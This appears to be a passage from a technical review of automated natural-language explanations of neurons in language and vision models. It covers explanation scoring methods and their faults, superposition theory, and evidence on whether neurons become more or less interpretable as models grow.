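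There is strong evidence that the choice of explainer matters. Bills and colleagues found that explanations improved slowly as the explainer got larger. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), which mainly studies the feature directions found by sparse autoencoders, also reports better explanations from larger explainers, but the benefit levels off, and explanations from Claude and from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored about the same. Larger models also scored higher when they predicted activations from identical explanations, so replacing both the explainer and the simulator with larger models would exaggerate the improvement in the explanations.

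Choi and colleagues tried to improve the explainer more systematically. For each neuron, they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write many candidate explanations from different sets of example texts. A simulator scored every candidate, and they kept the best. They then trained the explainer on these best explanations and had the trained version write 25 new candidates per neuron.

Five candidate explanations for one neuron in Llama's last layer scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best one said the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while others mentioned technical terms or the idea of stability. If the researchers had asked for only one explanation, they would most likely have concluded that the neuron was nearly unexplainable.

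Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 each text as a list of tokens and activations, which may also have made its explanations worse. Choi and colleagues, using GPT-4o mini as the explainer, got higher scores when they instead highlighted the strongly activating tokens. They suspect that the numbers break up the text and make it hard to read.

To compare the trained explainer with a person, one of the researchers wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen neurons, making about three attempts per neuron and checking the simulator's score after each. The researchers scored both sets of explanations first with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to simulate activations, then with Llama 3.1 70B given only instructions.

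| Simulator | Trained explainer | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instructions only | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The trained explainer did significantly better than the human expert with both simulators, whereas GPT-4 had done worse than people in 2023. But the comparison favoured the explainer, which chose from 25 candidate explanations while the expert chose from about three. The smaller simulator had also been trained on explanations written by a similar program. The explainer led by less with the larger simulator, which had no such training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trained simulator might learn links between certain phrases and activations that mean nothing to a person. A high score from it would then be weaker evidence that people can understand the neuron.

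Neurons that were hard for the program to explain also tended to be hard for the expert, with either simulator. The scores therefore seem to reflect differences between neurons as well as the skill of the explainer. If the same held across models of different sizes, part of the drop in scores that Bills and colleagues found would probably be due to neurons that are harder to explain.

### Comparing Llama with GPT-2 XL

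Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, yet the explanations for the sample of 100 of its neurons scored 0.61, against an average of 0.151 for GPT-2 XL. The sample still averaged 0.38 with the simulator that had no special training. A larger model can get higher explanation scores than a smaller one if the tools differ enough.

That doesn't mean that the decline with size would disappear with better tools, because many other things changed between the two projects:

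- Choi and colleagues kept the best of 25 explanations. In the sample of 100 neurons, they then scored the winner on separate texts, so the choice itself didn't inflate the result much.
- They scored each explanation on 20 strongly activating texts and only five random ones, which tends to favour explanations that cover only a neuron's strongest responses.
- They drew their example texts from a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, which gives more chances to find good examples for neurons that respond to something rare.
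- A Llama neuron can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the researchers explained the two sides separately.

The last difference may matter more than it seems, because Choi and colleagues effectively explain half a neuron at a time. One neuron in their examples has its most negative activations on texts about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive on phrases such as "the east coast". They could write a simple explanation for each side, whereas someone covering both in one short explanation would need to notice the contrast.

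Choi and colleagues studied only one model. Testing the rival explanation properly would require applying the improved method to several models from one family. If the drop became much smaller, GPT-4's limitations would be the likely cause, but if scores rose overall and the drop stayed about the same, the neurons themselves would be the more likely cause.

### Size comparisons since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the subject-size experiment in 2025 or 2026. Cost is one obstacle. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) applies the method of Bills and colleagues to every neuron in a single model, with GPT-4o mini as the explainer. It cites limited money and time as the reason for testing only one model.

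Scores from separate studies are a poor basis for comparing models of different sizes, because the choice of texts alone can change the average considerably. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored explanations of feature directions in a small language model, and the average ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections of text. Differences between model families also complicate the comparison. For the most active neurons, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports two scores per model, 0.62 and 0.59 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two models are nearly the same size, so parameter count is unlikely to explain the gap.

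Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) come closest to a new size comparison in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained 35 small language models on the same simple children's stories, in the same order. Most of the models had a built-in limit on how many neurons could be active at once. Seven had no such limit and differed only in the number of neurons per layer. They measured the interpretability of three of these seven.

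They used a simpler test than Bills and colleagues did. GPT-4o mini wrote an explanation of a neuron, then used it to sort 20 new texts into ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't. Guessing gives 0.5. Each average covers 100 randomly chosen neurons:

| Neurons per layer | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
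| 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |

Scores rose with size, the opposite of what Bills and colleagues found. The confidence intervals of neighbouring rows overlap, so neither increase is reliable by itself. The difference between the narrowest and widest models is about 0.10, or about 2.7 times its standard error, which makes it harder to attribute to chance. The wider models also predict text better, so legibility and task performance rose together in this case.

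All three models have five layers and differ only in width. The result therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's suggestion about later layers, which implies lower scores in models with more layers but implies nothing about width. The result also fits the survey of vision models, in which wider layers tended to score higher. Large language models usually have both more and wider layers than small ones, so the two effects could work against each other.

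These scores are weak evidence about ordinary language models. The neuron layers of the widest model contain only about 21 million weights, and children's stories cover a narrow range of topics. A wide model may have plenty of neurons for the few things it needs to represent, while a large model trained on web text may not. The sorting test also requires only telling active texts from inactive ones, not predicting the activation at each token, so a vague explanation can do better on it than on the correlation score.

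Korznikov and colleagues released all 35 models, with checkpoints saved at every 10% of training. Other researchers could use them to measure the effects of width and training time separately, though not the effect of adding layers. Explaining neurons in larger models has also become fairly cheap. Choi and colleagues spent about 4.6 US cents per neuron on explanations and scoring. At that price, explaining and scoring 2,000 neurons from each of five models would cost about $460, not counting the work of training a simulator that allows a fair comparison of all five models.

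## What the explanation scores measure and what they miss

GPT-4's explanations scored lower for larger subject models, but that drop is only as informative as the scores behind it.

### An audit of high-scoring explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues checked the highest-scoring explanations. They counted about 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL with an explanation that scores at least 0.8, and picked 300 of these at random.

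Researchers built two sets of sentences to test whether each neuron activates on everything that fits its explanation and on nothing else. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a large collection of text for words that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the explanation.

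Precision, the share of words fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of activating words that fit the explanation, averaged 0.50. The mean F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero, so the explanations do contain information about their own neurons. However, a neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

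The audit is strict because it counts any activation above zero, so a faint response to an unrelated word lowers recall as much as a strong one. OpenAI had claimed only that an explanation scoring 0.8 accounts for most of what strongly activates a neuron. The audit doesn't refute that, but it shows that a high score is a poor guide to the rest of the neuron's behaviour. The correlation between F1 and the explanation score was -0.1, but all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would hide most relationships.

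Some of the errors may come from vague wording. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". That phrase leaves unclear whether pasta counts, and the simulator and the audit may have treated such cases differently.

### How a wrong explanation can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong, so its precision is 0.50. The explanation score uses five top texts and five random ones. The simulator correctly predicts activity on "2000" in the top texts, and the mistake lowers the score only if "2001" also appears somewhere. If a share q of all texts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

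1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q.

If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance is about 0.5%, and the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score.

This calculation leaves out the top texts. A text that mentions 2000 is more likely than a random one to also mention 2001, so the true chance of catching this mistake is higher. The calculation is more accurate when the wrong part of an explanation is unrelated to the right part.

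### Swapping activations between inputs

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect how the model uses the concept. Suppose GPT-2 XL is given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", and the researchers replace one neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron encodes the year, the model should now output 2001.

They ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, swapping groups of neurons within a layer or across several neighbouring layers. On most tasks, choosing the neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. Numbers were the exception, but even there, choosing neurons whose activations followed the relevant words worked far better. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answers.

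A neuron can be interpretable even if its causal effect is weak. A model may spread a concept over hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little, and a person could still understand what activates each of them. Weak effects matter more for someone who wants to use the explanations to edit a model or predict its behaviour.

### Changing the prompt

Scores can change even when the subject model and its neurons stay the same. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) replaced the original prompt's list of tokens and activations with four simpler formats and tested them on neurons from GPT-2 XL, using a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The best format gives the plain text followed by a list of its strongly activating tokens, which makes the prompt less than half as long.

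| Explainer and neurons | Original format | Text plus token list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, random neurons | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| GPT-3.5, neurons OpenAI scored above 0.35 | 0.242 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4, random neurons | 0.121 | 0.124 |
| GPT-4, neurons OpenAI scored above 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.225 |

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the new format raised the average score for random neurons by 30%. With GPT-4 it made no significant difference, so the original format probably didn't lower OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 XL by much. The original format might lower scores more for larger subject models if their neurons are as hard for GPT-4 to explain as GPT-2 XL's are for GPT-3.5, but nobody appears to have tested this.

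The last row also suggests that the choice of simulator affects scores. OpenAI had scored all of these neurons above 0.35, yet they averaged only 0.228 here. Part of the drop is expected, because neurons selected for high scores tend to score lower when measured again. Five of the researchers, who didn't know which format had produced which explanation, rated GPT-4's explanations of such neurons at about 4.4 out of 5. People can therefore rate an explanation highly even when its score is low.

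### Detection and fuzzing scores

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo and colleagues propose yes-or-no tests that take less compute than simulation. In a detection test, a language model reads the explanation and several texts, and judges which texts activate the unit. In a fuzzing test, some tokens in each text are marked, and the language model judges whether they fit the explanation. Guessing scores 50% on both tests. The sorting test that Korznikov and colleagues ran on three small language models is a detection test.

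The same explanation can score very differently on different tests. One feature direction in Gemma 2 9B activates on parts of web links, and its explanation scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The scorer can easily match a marked link to the explanation, but it can't predict which part of the link activates the feature. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation scores is 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection.

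The choice of scorer affects some tests more than others. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude produced higher simulation scores.

The scores also depend on which texts the explainer is given. It described one feature as the concept of a buffer when given only the texts that activated the feature most. When it was given texts from the whole range of activations, its explanation also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another feature, which responds to leftovers and other mentions of food, the wider selection lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.57. If the mix of these two kinds of units changes with model size, a fixed way of choosing texts could suit one size better than another.

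### Sanity checks for scoring rules

A good scoring rule should penalise explanations that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds to pets. "Animal" and the correct explanation, "pet", both have a recall of 1, while "dog" and "pet" both have a precision of 1, so a rule that uses only recall or only precision can't identify the right answer.

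One study tested 18 scoring rules by damaging correct labels of what each input contains. One test deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The other doubles the number of positive labels by adding false ones, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A rule passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. Only five rules passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation.

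Correlation failed when the researchers computed it on a top-and-random sample of 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. Deleting labels lowered this score for 88% of neurons, but adding false labels lowered it for only 60%. The researchers also measured how well each scoring rule separates correct from incorrect explanations for neurons with a known function. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, ordinary correlation reached 0.88 and the top-and-random version reached 0.66.

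The reason is much the same as in the "2000" and "2001" example. Suppose a concept appears in one input in 1,000, and the test wrongly labels another one in 1,000 as containing it. The chance that 25 random inputs include a false label is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. In nearly all other cases, the score stays the same.

The problem gets worse as units become active less often. In simulations with units active on more than 10% of inputs, the extra labels changed the scores under every rule except recall. For less active units, the scores barely changed under several rules, including AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a negative one. Oikarinen and colleagues class the 2023 forced-choice task as a close relative of AUC, so human scores may share this weakness.

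### Ratings across the whole range of activations

In most crowd studies of written explanations, raters see only the images that activate a neuron most, so the studies measure only recall. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the correlation between explanation and activation over the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The study appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026 as *Beyond Top Activations*.

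Having people label every image would cost about $600 per explanation. The researchers therefore showed raters mostly images that were likely to affect the result, which they identified from the neuron's activations and SigLIP's predictions of what each image contains. They weighted the answers to correct for the uneven selection. This method cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30.

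Raters also made mistakes on about 13% of labels, which matters a lot for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, an error rate of 13% would produce about 6,500 false positives and 43 or 44 true positives. The researchers combined people's answers with SigLIP's estimates to reduce the effect of these errors.

The 2025 version compares five explanation methods on 100 neurons each from ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged a correlation of only 0.19, even though it is designed to cover the full range of activations. Two methods based on large language models averaged 0.12. The researchers think these two do worse partly because they look only at the strongest activations, which makes their explanations too specific.

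The study also shows that the choice of explanation method can change which model looks easier to explain. These are averages from a preliminary test in which SigLIP replaced the human raters:

| Explanation method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.297 |

ResNet-50 is clearly ahead with Describe-and-Dissect and clearly behind with Linear Explanations. Without SigLIP's estimates, humans rated ResNet-50 higher with every method, but its lead varied from about 0.03 to 0.09. The two models differ in architecture and layer type as well as size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, but it is good evidence that an explainer can suit one subject model better than another. GPT-4's limitations could explain the drop in larger language models only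 if GPT-4 also suited some subject models better than others.

### Scoring well without the explanation

Some tests of explanations can be passed without reading the explanations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts explanations of model features. The active examples there are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the explanations.

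Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks in the inactive examples were placed at random instead, the rule would score 88.0% and beat the language models in only about half of the runs. Another shortcut, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 96.9%, because inactive examples have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

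The size trend in language models comes from simulation scores, which a different shortcut can inflate. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top texts first. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted constant activity throughout those five texts and none in the others, and got an average score of 0.227. GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160 on the same neurons. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it can't have used this shortcut. This shows that a simulator can score fairly well just by telling active texts from inactive ones, without locating the tokens on which the neuron is active.

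This also affects comparisons between simulators. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.197 on the 400 neurons, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from distinguishing between texts and only 0.010 from predicting activity within them.

In Chen's test, Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred snippets for 49 features and 0.331 on longer passages cut at random positions. The features ranked similarly on both (the rank correlation was 0.73), so Chen didn't find that shortcuts change which features score best. With shuffled explanations, Jev scored only 0.013 on the longer passages, so it does use the explanations. The test covers one scorer and features from one model, so a shortcut could still help more with some subject models than with others.

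### Which faults could make scores fall with size

A scoring fault that affects all models equally can shrink a drop in scores from smaller to larger models, but it can't create one. If a weak simulator cut every score by 40%, a drop from 0.30 to 0.20 would become a drop from 0.18 to 0.12. A fault can produce a drop by itself only if its effect depends on something that changes as models grow. The possible faults below are based on reasoning, and no study appears to have tested them across model sizes.

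**Sparser firing.** Neurons in larger models may be active on fewer tokens, perhaps because they respond to more specific things. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on k tokens in each of five top texts and 0 everywhere else, including five random texts. Each text has 64 tokens. A simulator that recognises the top texts but predicts the same activation for every token in them will score

√(p/(1 − p)), where p = k/128.

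This gives 0.29 if ten tokens per top text are active and 0.09 if only one is. An explanation that correctly names the topic but not the tokens scores much lower on the sparser neuron. If GPT-4 often writes such explanations, scores could fall as models grow even if a person could learn just as much from the explanations.

Sparser firing could also raise scores. Random texts would rarely contain the extra words that an overly broad explanation covers, so fewer of these explanations would lose points. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

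Using the same number of random texts for every model doesn't make the test equally hard. If a neuron is active in 20% of texts, the chance that at least one of five random texts activates it is 67%. If it is active in 0.1% of texts, the chance is 0.5%. In a top-and-random sample, the rarer neuron's activations on the random texts are nearly all zero, which makes them easy to predict. Under random-only scoring, there is almost nothing to predict for that neuron except slight fluctuations, so even a perfect explanation may score close to zero.

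Sparser firing would thus lower random-only scores more than top-and-random scores. More polysemantic neurons would produce the same pattern, so comparing the two scores across model sizes wouldn't separate these causes unless researchers also reported how often each model's neurons are active.

Rare activity also makes individual scores noisier. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives a formula for the margin of error in AUC. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, it bounds the error at about 0.02 for a concept found in 10% of images, but at about 0.19 for one found in 0.1%. This noise should mostly average out over thousands of neurons, but it could distort a count of neurons that score above 0.8. It could also distort an average over the best of many explanations if the selected explanations are not scored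 again on new texts.

If neurons in larger models more often respond to a word only in certain contexts, and GPT-4's explanations mention the word but not the context, the effect on scores depends on how common the word is. For example, a neuron might respond to "like" only in similes but have the explanation "the word 'like'". If ten texts of 64 tokens contain five similes and three other uses of "like", and all the activations are equally strong, the score is 0.79. A rare word might never appear outside its usual context, in which case leaving out the context would not lower the score.

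Top-and-random scoring would therefore capture only part of the increase in context dependence, and even that part may not mean that the neurons are less legible. "The word 'like' in similes" is easy enough to understand, and a person who saw the same texts might have noticed the similes.

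## Why a neuron may respond to several things, and what size predicts

Faults in scoring can give one model a lower score than another even when their neurons are equally legible, but the neurons of small and large models may also differ in legibility. Superposition is the main theory of how they might differ, but it does not predict that legibility always rises or always falls with model size.

### Five features in two dimensions

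Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a toy model that squeezes n feature values through a layer with only m dimensions and then tries to recover them. Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ in the layer, and these directions are the columns of a weight matrix W. The layer h adds up the directions of the features that are present, each multiplied by its value, and the output x′ reads the values back:

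h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is an adjustable offset called the bias. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The readout for a feature includes its own value and interference from every other feature that is present. Each of those features contributes its value times Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which is zero when the two features' directions are at right angles. A plane has room for only two such directions, so a third feature must either interfere with the others or be left out.

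The researchers trained the model to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Opposite directions work well because of the ReLU. If feature A points right and feature B points left, an input with only A gives a positive readout for A and a negative one for B, which the ReLU sets to zero. The readout fails only when both are present and cancel out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that without the ReLU, a linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

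The pentagon involves more interference. With directions of length 1, no bias and feature values of 1, the readouts are:

| Feature | Direction | Only feature 1 present | Features 1 and 3 present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 |

The errors are small when only one feature is present, and the trained model reduces them further with a negative bias. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, the readout is strongest for feature 2, which is absent.

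Such collisions are less common when features are sparser. If each of the five features is present half the time, 84% of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two. This share falls to 20% if each feature is present 10% of the time, and to 2% if each is present 1% of the time. At that last level of sparsity, the model gains more from storing three extra features than it loses from collisions.

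Elhage and colleagues also define how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature with its own dimension has D = 1, and each feature in a pair pointing in opposite directions has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, so the five values add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

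### From shared dimensions to mixed neurons

The layer in this toy model has no activation function, so its two axes aren't neurons in the usual sense. But the pentagon still shows why superposition makes neurons polysemantic. No rotation can align all five directions with the two axes, so at least one axis must respond to several features.

Elhage and colleagues then added an activation function to the layer and trained models with ten features and five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron responded to a single feature. As features became rarer, some neurons began to respond to more than one feature while others stayed monosemantic. When features were present at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair, each neuron responds to four features. The model can still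 tell the features apart because no two activate the same pair. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs at each setting, so a typical run may show a less regular pattern.

In a third model, with 100 features and 40 neurons, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mixture of features. The researchers point out that language-model neurons often behave like this. This pattern would also help explain why people do much worse in the forced-choice task when the query images are less extreme.

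A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence that its layer has more features than neurons. In a layer with two neurons, two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. The feature directions don't overlap, yet both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions, not by the neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cites work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though features did not outnumber neurons, and it describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

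### How mixing lowers an explanation score

A simple model shows how much an explanation score loses when a neuron mixes concepts. The formula is an original calculation, not a published result. It rests on these assumptions:

- The neuron activates with a strength of 1 on k unrelated concepts and is otherwise inactive.
- Each concept appears on a share p of tokens, and no two appear on the same token.
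- The explanation names one of the concepts, and the simulator predicts that concept perfectly.
- The scoring texts are representative of ordinary text.

The real activations average kp and the simulated ones average p. Their covariance is p − kp², and their variances are kp(1 − kp) and p(1 − p). The correlation is therefore

r = (p − kp²) / √(kp(1 − kp) × p(1 − p)) = √((1 − kp) / (k(1 − p))).

When the concepts are rare, kp and p are close to zero, so the score r is about 1/√k. This gives 0.71 for a neuron that responds to two concepts, 0.50 for four and 0.32 for ten. An explanation that names j of the k concepts scores about √(j/k), so naming three out of four gives 0.87.

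If the simulator predicts the named concept with a correlation of c, a neuron that mixes k equal concepts scores about c/√k, so a low score can reflect mixing, a poor explanation, or both. GPT-2 XL's average score of 0.151 would correspond to about 44 equal concepts per neuron if the simulator predicted the named concept perfectly, but only about four if c were 0.3. An average score alone is therefore weak evidence of how many concepts the neurons mix.

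Real neurons rarely respond equally to everything. If concept i has strength aᵢ and frequency pᵢ, an explanation that names only concept 1 scores about

r ≈ a₁√p₁ / √(Σ aᵢ²pᵢ).

For example, suppose a neuron responds to four concepts, one of them three times as strongly as each of the others. If all four are equally common, an explanation that names only the main concept scores 3/√12, or 0.87, even though the neuron is polysemantic. If the weaker concepts are each ten times as common as the main one, the score falls to 0.48. The score measures how much of the neuron's total activity the explanation covers, which depends only partly on the number of concepts. Top-and-random scoring would hide much of the mixing in this neuron.

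### What theory predicts for larger models

The average number of concepts per neuron is

k = (number of features × neurons per feature) / number of neurons.

In the toy model with ten features, two neurons per feature and five neurons, this gives k = 4 features per neuron. Adding neurons lowers k only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. Suppose a model gets 16 times as many neurons, and each feature still uses the same number of them. If the model learns four times as many features, k falls to a quarter and the score predicted by 1/√k doubles. If it learns 64 times as many, k quadruples and the predicted score halves. Both results assume that the explainer does equally well on each model.

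Elhage and colleagues found in their first toy model that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned, as long as many more features were available. The number of features per dimension therefore stayed the same as the model grew. They left open whether superposition in real models would disappear, stay constant or increase with scale.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports the more hopeful result that toy models with more neurons had more monosemantic ones. Once neurons outnumbered features, extra neurons hardly improved performance and mostly became monosemantic. This result depends on a fixed number of features, which the developer of a language model can't set the way a toy model's designer can.

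In the toy model from *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), crowding, the number of features stored per dimension, first rises with width and then falls. The model had 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 present at once. Narrow models gave many features no direction. Wider models stored more features, and crowding peaked at around the width where all of them were stored. Beyond that width there were no features left to add, so doubling the width halves the crowding. This critical width grows roughly as E × ln(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present. Here that is 50 × ln(200), or about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. The critical width is larger if some features are more common than others.

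Nobody knows which side of such a peak a large language model is on. The supply of rare features worth learning, such as facts about obscure people, may be practically endless. Width alone need not stop a model from storing them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that when few features are active at once, the number of features a layer can hold and read out grows exponentially with its width.

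*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), studies both a toy model and real language models. It distinguishes weak superposition, where a model stores only the most common features cleanly, from strong superposition, where it stores all of them with overlaps. In the strong case, the average squared overlap between two feature directions and the error caused by interference are both roughly proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width. The researchers tested this on OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps roughly followed 1/m, and the error scaled as width to the power of −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1.

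This is good evidence that interference falls as language models get wider, but it doesn't show that their neurons become easier to read. Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into token predictions. The vocabulary doesn't grow with the model, so the number of features per dimension had to fall as width increased. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50 tokens per dimension at a width of 1,000 and 12.5 at a width of 4,000. The vocabulary doesn't limit the number of concepts inside a model, so the number of concepts per dimension need not fall.

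Individual neurons can be hard to interpret even when features overlap very little. If a model spreads every feature evenly over all m neurons, with weights of about ±1/√m, the squared overlap between two features will typically be about 1/m. Widening the layer therefore makes the features easier to separate using all the neurons together, but each neuron still responds to every feature.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) analyses when neurons should match single variables, using an idealised classifier whose data come from a set of hidden variables. If a layer has fewer neurons than the number of independent combinations of those variables that the labels depend on, the best possible network generally distorts the variables. With at least that many neurons, the best network recovers the relevant information undistorted, but may still mix several variables in one neuron.

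One neuron per variable is optimal under stricter conditions: the numbers of neurons, variables and relevant combinations must all be equal, activations can't be negative, and something must favour small activations. The theorem doesn't cover layers with more neurons than variables. So having enough neurons removes one obstacle to legibility but doesn't guarantee it.

Training may not find the best network either. When Zhou and Klindt trained networks with five variables and five neurons, only three of ten runs came close to one variable per neuron within a million training steps. When they added weight decay, which penalises large weights, all ten runs came close at the strongest setting they tried. Two models of the same size can therefore differ in how much their neurons mix variables because of differences in training.

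### Measurements across model sizes

The most direct measurement so far suggests that larger models have more interpretable neurons, but that these make up a smaller share of all their neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in separately trained models. They gave two models the same inputs and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each correlated most strongly with the other. The language models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and the vision models from about 80 million to 5 billion.

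The number of Rosetta neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7. The language models had from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold range. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of Rosetta neurons rises about tenfold over that range, while their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of its starting value. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the matching procedure alone doesn't produce the result.

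Dravid and colleagues also report that Rosetta neurons became more selective and closer to monosemantic in larger networks, while the other neurons, a growing group, stayed less selective. They explain this with a model in which the most useful features get their own neurons and the rest share neurons. The model assumes that features always outnumber neurons, so it shows how the pattern could arise under superposition but isn't independent evidence for superposition.

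This kind of split could lower average explanation scores even as the number of legible neurons rises. Suppose, for illustration, that Rosetta neurons score 0.40 and all others score 0.10. If 20% of a small model's neurons are Rosetta neurons, the average is 0.16. If the share is 4% in a model with 50 times as many neurons, the average is 0.11, even though ten times as many neurons score 0.40. This might partly explain why GPT-4's explanations scored lower for larger language models, but nobody appears to have scored explanations of Rosetta neurons and other neurons separately across model sizes.

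However, matching neurons across models is an imperfect test of legibility. A neuron may respond to one clear thing but have no counterpart in the other model. A polysemantic neuron may also have a match. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence which ones share a dimension, so two models trained on similar data could mix the same concepts.

Zhou and Klindt provide some support for the link. They computed the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) for neurons in four vision models and checked how strongly each neuron correlated with its best match in another model. Neurons with a higher MIS had closer matches in all twelve comparisons. The pattern was weaker across three language models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama-1.1B. The inputs to the language models were single words, so the test couldn't detect neurons that depend on context. Nearly all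 neurons also did so well on the underlying task that the researchers had to use a finer measure than accuracy. They didn't test whether the MIS changes with model size, and three models from different families would be too few to show this.

Two related papers measure monosemanticity itself and find that it declines with size. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) reports that switching off a neuron for French text hurts a small model more than a large one. It suggests that large models rely less on monosemantic neurons, but a large model might instead have several neurons that each respond only to French. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring 1,000 random neurons from each size of model on how selectively each one responds to its best-matching feature from a labelled set. The average score clearly dropped as models grew.

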